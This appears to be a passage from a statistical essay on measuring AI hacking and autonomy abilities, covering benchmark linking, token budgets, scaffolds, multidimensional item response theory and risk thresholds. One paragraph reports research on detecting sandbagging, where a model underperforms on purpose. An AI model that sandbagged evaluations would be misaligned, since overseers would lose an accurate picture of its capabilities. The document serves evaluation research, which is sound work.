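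CyberGym already has levels with and without hints, but its saturation limits its use for linking the two. ExploitBench would work better. A dozen systems could attempt its 41 vulnerabilities with the patch and again without it, and CVE-Bench could provide a second link if the same systems also ran it with descriptions. The runs without hints should give credit for any flaw that yields the required capability. Otherwise the hint would also tell the agent which flaw counts, as it does in CyberGym. Epoch AI cites results from Anthropic in which the strongest models crash the program in CyberGym more than 95% of the time if any crash is accepted.

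The existing data can answer a different question, namely which systems do relatively better when the flaw is described. For this the analyst gives each system m its own term, gₘ:

score = σ(α(C + gₘx − D))

Here x is 1 for benchmarks that describe the flaw and 0 for the others, and the average of all the gₘ is set to 0. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview's average score is 0.67 logits above GPT-5.5's on ExploitBench, which provides the patch, and 0.23 logits below it on CTF-Archive, a difference of about 0.9 logits between the two benchmarks. This difference could reflect greater skill at using a described flaw or greater skill with browser engines. Running the same tasks with and without the description would separate the two explanations.

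### Task results or benchmark averages

Fitting individual tasks makes it easier to account for hints, because each run can have its own hint level, number of attempts and budget, and the formula can include a term for each. In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use models of this family, generalised linear mixed models, to estimate the difficulty of AI benchmark tasks and break down the sources of variation.

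An average score also doesn't show how widely task difficulties vary within a benchmark. Suppose all the tasks in one benchmark have a difficulty of 0, while half the tasks in another are at −4 and half at +4. A system with an ability of 0 scores 50% on both, but improving by one logit raises its score to 73% on the first and only 52% on the second. The reason is visible in task-level results, but an analyst who has only averages must infer it from the slope, which requires scores from models of several different abilities. Impossible tasks are also easier to handle in a task-level fit because they barely change the ability estimates, whereas a fit to averages has to include a ceiling to account for them.

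The pattern of results can also reveal sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and could detect simple forms of sandbagging. Those benchmarks measure how safely models behave, so the method still needs to be tested on hacking tasks.

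CAISI weights benchmarks equally, which gives up one advantage of task-level data. Splitting CTF-Archive into two benchmarks would give its challenges more weight and the other cyber tests less, as in Epoch AI's index. CAISI also runs every test itself, which limits how many it can include. Its cyber fit uses four benchmarks, compared with about fifteen in Epoch AI's first Cyber-ECI. A fit with 35 models also has the small-sample problems that Jiang and colleagues found.

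Epoch AI's approach is much cheaper, but it depends on which scores developers choose to publish. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI found a lag of about eight months using its own suite, which it had committed to in advance and which included tests that aren't public. Epoch AI explains that it reduces the bias from selective reporting in its general index by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. It also gives a model a domain index only if at least two of its scores in that domain lie between 5% and 95%, so Kimi K3's ExploitBench result wouldn't have been enough by itself.

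Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested how well developers' own scores predict the ranking of models on other benchmarks. They collected 5,371 scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, only 10.3% of the possible combinations, and merged them into one ranking using a curve much like Epoch AI's. They then withheld whole families of benchmarks and checked how well the merged ranking predicted the rankings on them. In their stricter comparison, using all the available benchmarks instead of a selection of ten raised the average rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839. A plain average of standardised scores reached 0.827, so the curves improved the predictions only slightly. Evaluators who need distances in logits still need a model of this kind, but predicting rankings well doesn't show that its distances are right.

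Lin and Lin also address the double counting of similar benchmarks. Their method compares the benchmarks' written descriptions and gives less weight to a benchmark whose description is similar to many others. The weights made almost no difference to prediction (0.839 with them, 0.840 without) but made the ranking harder to distort. When Lin and Lin added complete copies of an existing benchmark, models moved by 0.63 places on average, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. When different models had scores on different copies, the weights could distort the ranking more than equal weights did. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it had scores for.

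Weights of this kind could reduce the influence of UK AISI's four tiers in the Cyber-ECI, but they would handle hints poorly. The hinted and unhinted versions of a benchmark would have almost identical descriptions, so the method would treat them as near-copies, even though the evaluator wants to measure the difference between them.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of Anthropic's work, reports that Anthropic introduced its own capability index in its safety evaluations of Mythos Preview. The index adapts Epoch AI's method and can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks. According to a companion page, *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch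 AI's. Connecting them better would require scores for more models on both sets of benchmarks, and only Anthropic can run the internal ones.

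## Whether cyber and autonomy results reflect one ability

A merged scale gives each system one number, which can represent both hacking and autonomous work only if systems that are better at one are correspondingly better at the other. Results can also differ between benchmarks because the agents had more tokens or a better scaffold on one than on the other. An analyst has to account for these conditions before treating a difference in results as a difference in ability.

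### What a larger token budget changes

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment run with the security company Irregular. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on part of its private cyber suite, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on part of its own. Older models improved with the larger budgets, but models released in November 2025 improved more and could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

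AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 2.1 logits, slightly more than the gain from the full set of hints in RangeBench. At 0.9 logits per doubling of human working time, that gain would make the model's time horizon about five times as long. AISI found that larger token budgets lengthened its horizon estimates, though it had too few runs to measure success rates precisely.

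Fifty million tokens would also allow 25 separate attempts of 2 million each. If each short attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, much more than 30%. But an average of 5% could also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, in which case repeated attempts would not raise the success rate. The tasks that models solved only after 10 million tokens suggest that some attacks need one long run.

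A budget can enter the item response formula as a term of its own:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θₛ + γₛ log₂(B / B₀) − b

Here B is the budget, B₀ is a reference budget, and γ (gamma) is how many logits system s gains each time the budget doubles. The formula is approximate, since AISI found steady gains in percentage points and not in logits. If γ differs between systems, which one ranks higher can depend on the budget. Suppose system A has an ability of 0 at 2.5 million tokens and gains 0.2 logits per doubling, while system B starts at −0.5 and gains 0.45. Their abilities are equal at 10 million tokens, and system B is ahead by 0.5 logits at 40 million.

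AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit for time horizons but allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges. Performance on the ranges would probably still improve with more tokens, especially for recent models. A fixed limit makes results comparable over time, but it restricts the newest systems the most.

Larger token budgets may improve results more on some tasks than on others, which makes it harder to tell whether cyber and autonomy results reflect one ability. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains from very large budgets may not extend to all software tasks. An evaluator who ran cyber tasks with 50 million tokens and software tasks with 2 million could then mistake the effect of the budget for greater ability on cyber tasks. Budgets can differ even within one organisation, as when CAISI allowed half as many weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified as on CTF-Archive.

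### Separating the model from the scaffold

*Agent psychometrics* splits an agent's ability into one part for the model and one for the scaffold:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ(model) + θ(scaffold) − b

If model and scaffold effects are additive, a scaffold that adds 0.5 logits for one model adds 0.5 logits for every model. To estimate the two effects separately, an analyst needs models that ran in several scaffolds and scaffolds that ran several models. AgentCyberRange meets this condition only in part. Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all ran in Claude Code, so they can be compared. But GPT-5.5 ran only in Codex, and no other model ran there, so an analyst can't tell how much of its lead comes from Codex.

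The researchers tested the formula on public results from coding benchmarks. They held out all results for some agents whose model and scaffold each also appeared in other agents, then predicted which tasks the held-out agents would solve. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well the predictions separate successes from failures.

| Prediction based on | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
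|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model part plus scaffold part | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| A fit that included the hidden results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The sum of two parts did almost as well as a fit made with the answers included. It also gives an evaluator an initial estimate of a new combination's ability before the combination attempts any tasks in SWE-bench Verified. That estimate was off by 0.79 logits on average, about as accurate as testing on 10 randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, having the initial estimate no longer helped.

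The method was much weaker on an entirely new benchmark. Its best AUCs were 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, a test of speeding up programs, compared with about 0.91 for fits that included the results. For a new benchmark, the method also had to estimate every task's difficulty from its description and files.

*Agent psychometrics* warns that the formula may also stop working if developers increasingly train models together with specialised scaffolds. A scaffold would then help its own developer's model more than other models. Nobody seems to have tested the formula on hacking tasks. An evaluator could test it by running four or five models in each of three scaffolds on the same tasks, with the same budget.

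A statistical model can also include terms for other evaluation settings. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the UK, the EU and Australia used hierarchical statistical models to estimate how individual settings affected success on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 interactive coding tasks. Once every setting has its own term, any remaining disagreement between benchmarks is better evidence that they measure separate abilities.

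### Two models that change places

Within each benchmark, CAISI ran Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with the same scaffold and budget, and with the developers' system-level safeguards off. Mythos Preview led on ExploitBench (57.2% to 40.7%) but trailed on CTF-Archive (65.6% to 70.5%).

The gap on ExploitBench is 16.5 points. CAISI gives each score a standard error of 1.1 points, so the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points, a tenth of the gap itself. The true error is probably larger because the flags aren't independent results. In the worst case, where each of the 41 vulnerabilities counts as a single pass or fail, the standard error would be about 11 points, and chance could explain the gap.

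On CTF-Archive the gap is 4.9 points with a standard error of 3.9, so its 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 12.5. Because the interval includes zero, this result alone doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better at these challenges. Both models attempted the same 285 challenges and would tend to find the same ones hard, which would make the real standard error somewhat smaller than 3.9. Calculating how much smaller would require the results for each challenge.

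Comparing the two gaps is the better test of a single ability. Under a Rasch model, the system with the higher ability should lead on both benchmarks. Averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty can shrink its lead but can't reverse it. The two gaps differ by about 0.9 logits. With the published errors, the standard error of that difference is 0.19, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the worst case for ExploitBench, the standard error would be 0.48, and the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

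AISI's tests show a similar pattern. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 narrowly beat Mythos Preview on the institute's isolated expert-level tasks, scoring 71.4%. But AISI found that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, one of its ranges, in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model is a small sample, and the two comparisons may involve different versions of Mythos Preview.

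GLM-5.2's results are weaker evidence that cyber and autonomy are separate abilities. CAISI found the model similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability, but similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber. That two-month difference is small for a method that matches a model to its nearest neighbour. The stronger evidence is that GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI built and whose tasks hadn't leaked. GLM-5.2 may be relatively good at hacking, or its developer may have trained it on material similar to ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, which are public.

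### Giving each system several abilities

Multidimensional item response theory gives each system several abilities and each task a weight for every one of them. With two abilities, the formula is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where a₁ and a₂ are the weights and d sets the difficulty. If θ₁ is skill at finding flaws and θ₂ is skill at exploiting them, a task that describes the flaw would have a small a₁ and a large a₂. Two systems can then change places between benchmarks, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did, without any contradiction. The same formula can account for hints that help some systems more than others, since a hint that names the vulnerable page lowers a₁.

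In this formula, one skill can make up for another, which isn't always realistic. Suppose system A has an ability of 1 at both searching and exploiting, while system B has 4 at searching and −2 at exploiting. On a task with a difficulty of 0 and a weight of 0.5 for each skill, both have a 73% chance of success. But if a system has to find the flaw and then exploit it, and each step has a difficulty of 0, the chances multiply. A succeeds in 73% × 73% = 53% of attempts, and B in 98% × 12% = 12%. Many attacks require steps in sequence like this, so a sum of skills can badly overrate a system with one serious weakness.

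A statistical model with more abilities also requires more data. The analyst has to fix a zero point and a unit for a single ability, and with two abilities the directions of the ability axes are arbitrary as well. For example, a model that uses "searching" and "exploiting" predicts exactly the same results as one that uses "general hacking skill" and "searching minus exploiting", once the weights are adjusted to match. The names analysts give to abilities are therefore interpretations that the data alone can't confirm.

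### Choosing the number of abilities by prediction

A formula with two abilities always fits the existing results at least as well as a formula with one, because setting the second ability to zero gives the one-ability formula. A fair way to compare them is therefore to fit both formulas to some of the results and check which better predicts the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian did this with proper scoring rules, which give honest probabilities the best expected score. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome, so lower is better. If an agent succeeds, a prediction of 90% scores 0.01 and a prediction of 60% scores 0.16. The Brier score suits safety evaluators better than the AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions and so stays the same if they are all far too low but in the right order.

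Their best-fitting formula for METR's tasks still gives each system one ability, but adds a separate random deviation for each pair of system and task, much like the task effect u used in linking. A second ability might explain some of these deviations, but so might leaked solutions or a system's familiarity with a particular program.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six structures on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six question-and-answer benchmarks. In the table, misfit is RMSEA, a standard measure for which lower is better, and the AUC is for held-out results.

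| Structure | Misfit | AUC on held-out results |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| A separate ability for each benchmark, all correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| One general ability behind the benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| One general ability plus an unrelated extra ability for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with correlated extra abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

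The most flexible structure fit the data best but made nearly the worst predictions. A single general ability predicted fairly well, and adding a separate ability for each benchmark improved the predictions. The structure with completely unrelated abilities also scored 0.95, but it would be useless for predicting autonomy from cyber results alone, because one ability would carry no information about another.

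Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) used a similar structure in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. A general ability affects performance on every question, and other abilities have weights that vary by question. They had 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions in 163 tasks. In each of 20 trials, they learned the weights from 55 models, then used the other ten models' answers to a few questions from some tasks to predict their scores on other tasks.

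After 16 well-chosen questions, the predictions for 112 unseen tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and after 128 questions by less than 6. The formula with several abilities did better than one-dimensional item response theory.

This is strong evidence that language-model skills are correlated, but it comes from short questions and mostly from models that don't reason at length before answering. Krumdick and colleagues divided the tasks at random, and the 163 tasks come from only 27 datasets, so an unseen task often closely resembled tasks the models had answered. To learn whether hacking is a separate ability, an analyst would have to hide every hacking task at once.

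### How much one factor explains

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that explain the correlations between scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance.

If abilities have a standard deviation of 2 logits and a general factor explains 75% of the variance, the remaining quarter still has a standard deviation of 1 logit. Some of that is measurement error, but real differences in skill of this size would matter. If a system would be expected to solve a task 12% of the time based on its general ability, the plausible range for its actual success rate would be 2% to 50%.

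Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a less dominant factor in the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component had positive weights on all the main benchmarks and explained about half of the variance. A second component was borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

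Epoch AI filled in missing scores from those of similar models, and this may have hidden further differences. The second component is relevant here because it separates agentic work from other skills, though it doesn't divide agentic work into hacking and autonomy. Most of the models in the analysis date from 2024 and 2025.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on every task, so a developer who raises it improves all the scores. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for safety because in a contingent world a developer could train a model heavily on hacking and barely change its other scores.

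Progress over time makes it even harder to tell whether cyber and autonomy results reflect one ability or separate ones. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. It warns that correlations tend to be higher between benchmarks that cover many years of models, because a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost anything.

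A shared trend over time can make otherwise unrelated skills look strongly correlated. Suppose two skills have nothing in common except that both improve from year to year. If the shared trend has a standard deviation of 2 logits across the models in the sample, and each skill's independent variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, their correlation is 0.94. Among models released in the same month, the correlation is zero. Evaluators usually want to compare new systems with their closest rivals, so the relevant correlations are those among models with similar release dates.

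For the same reason, similar rates of progress are weak evidence of one ability. AISI calculates from METR's results that software time horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber. Two separate skills could easily improve at similar rates if developers put similar effort into both.

Even benchmarks that share a label can measure several things. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to describe the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly. Models that strictly refused harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, so two of the benchmarks had strong negative correlations with a third. These benchmarks measure behaviour, not skill, but a single "safety score" would have averaged negatively correlated results.

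### No joint test of cyber and autonomy

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether cyber and autonomy results reflect one ability. Such a test would fit one-ability and two-ability formulas to results from the same systems on both kinds of task, then compare the formulas' predictions. No published fit seems to include RepliBench, AISI's test of self-replication skills, alongside a cyber benchmark.

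Two studies come fairly close to testing this. In *BRIDGE*, Liu and colleagues fitted one ability per model to METR's tasks, Cybench and three other benchmarks. When they removed half of the results, the models' estimated abilities kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This stability isn't evidence of a single ability, because an average of two different skills can be just as stable. The choice of benchmarks also affected the ranking. *BRIDGE* placed Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI's index placed them in the opposite order.

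*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected 923,158 results from 30 agent benchmarks, again including Cybench and METR's tasks. A Rasch model fitted to these results ranked 74 AI models similarly to Epoch AI's general index (a correlation of 0.84). But Cybench contributes only 15 tasks and 8 agents, or roughly one result in 8,000, so the AI models could differ enormously in hacking skill without visibly changing the fit.

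*Messier* shows uneven progress. By 2026, taking the best agent on each task, success had reached 97% on tests of calling software functions, 80% in programming and 57% in office work. The tests differ in difficulty, so these results don't prove that the abilities are separate. The data allow separate scores for different kinds of task, so they could be used to test this properly if somebody added more cyber results.

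A direct test would run the same systems, with the same scaffold and budgets, on AISI's cyber tasks, METR's software tasks and RepliBench. The analyst would hide each system's autonomy results in turn and predict them from its cyber results, first using a model with a single ability and then using one that adds a separate cyber ability. The number of systems would again be the main limit. If cyber and autonomy abilities had a correlation of 0.8, a sample of 12 systems would give a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.94, and a sample of 30 would give one from about 0.6 to 0.9. Including systems of very different ages would narrow the interval, but the shared trend would again affect the correlation.

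### What a general score is good for

The reasons for using a single ability score are mainly practical. General ability predicts most scores reasonably well, a single scale can combine tests that have few systems in common, and a formula with fewer abilities is less likely to fit noise. With only a few dozen systems, an evaluator may be unable to estimate a second ability well enough for it to help. A general score is also a sensible warning sign, because a system far ahead of its predecessors overall will probably be ahead in hacking too.

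The case against using a single overall score is that danger can come from one skill. Cyber is one of five equally weighted domains in CAISI's overall score. A gain of 1 logit in cyber would nearly triple a system's odds of success at hacking. If all five domains were equally informative, that gain alone would raise the overall score by about 0.2 logits, or 35 points on CAISI's scale. This is little more than the margin of error for the leading models, whose 95% intervals are about ± 28 points.

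CAISI's separate cyber score mostly avoids this problem, but a smaller version remains. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive rank Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in opposite orders, and a cyber average hides that difference.

The right summary depends on what the evaluator means by capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state this first, because a score counts as evidence of capability only under some theory of what capability is. A plain average treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory assumes an underlying ability and gives more credit for harder questions. Skill-mastery models assume a list of distinct skills, and the analyst must specify which skills each task needs and whether it needs all of them or any one is enough.

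Jo and Wilson applied each of four theories to the results of seven open models on eight sets of questions. The rankings from averages and from item response theory mostly agreed, but the interpretations could differ. One model had the same accuracy on two sets of questions but a higher estimated ability on the set with harder questions. Two skill models gave clearly different estimates of social reasoning, because in one of them missing knowledge of the world could explain the same failures. In a cyber evaluation, an analyst could likewise blame a failed intrusion on poor searching or on poor exploitation, depending on which skills they assumed the task needed.

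They propose that evaluators publish a short card stating what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to underlying skills, which sources of variation were held fixed, and whether other theories lead to the same conclusion. To the objections that benchmarks are just engineering tools, or that only predicting real outcomes matters, they reply that both uses are legitimate but interpreting a score still requires assumptions, and leaving these unstated does harm when others reuse the score for a different purpose. Dangerous capability evaluations are a good example, since many of their benchmarks began as ways to compare products.

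### What a risk threshold needs

A risk threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or government has decided to act, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying a release. It has to refer to something a system could do, such as taking over a company network without human help. An ability of 1.2, or 1,260 points, doesn't describe such an event. To turn it into a probability that the attack succeeds, an evaluator needs the attack's difficulty on the same scale, for an agent with a stated budget, scaffold and amount of help.

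A system's chance of completing a particular attack will be uncertain even when its ability estimate is precise. Suppose the threshold is a 50% chance of completing the attack, and a system's general ability implies a 27% chance, or −1 logit. If the ability estimate has a standard error of 0.3 logits, and success at this attack varies among equally able systems with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the 95% range for the system's chance of success runs from about 5% to 74%. The system has about a one-in-six chance of being above the threshold. Twenty attempts at the attack itself, with five successes, would give a range of 9% to 49%. This is a better estimate for this one attack, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about general ability.

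The scoring rule also matters when a threshold is set on agents' success rates. *Messier* includes 1,000 legal tasks on which each attempt has to pass many checks. Only 0.17% of attempts passed every check, but 30% passed at least half, so the success rate changed by a factor of nearly 200 depending on the rule. Krsteski and colleagues found that the choice of rule hardly affected the ranking of agents (a correlation of 0.975, though with only five agents).

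The definition of a threshold also has to specify how hard an attacker might try. AISI's model, with a 5% success rate at one budget and 30% at another, could be below a threshold at the first budget and above it at the second. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average, so at a 30% success rate a success would cost about $33. An evaluator can compare that figure with what an attacker would be willing to pay.

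Two systems with equal ability may not be equally dangerous. An ability score doesn't reflect refusals if the evaluator has removed them from the test. CAISI turned off system-level safeguards to measure what the American models could do, but the public versions have them. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy can remove any safeguards it has.

Finally, AISI's ranges have had no active defenders. AISI acknowledges that its results can't show when AI will reach a particular capability threshold, or how well these skills would work against defended systems, and it is adding active defences to future tests. Until evaluators have results from those tests, they can use a general or cyber-wide score to choose which systems to test more closely, but they will have to test the specific attack to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold.
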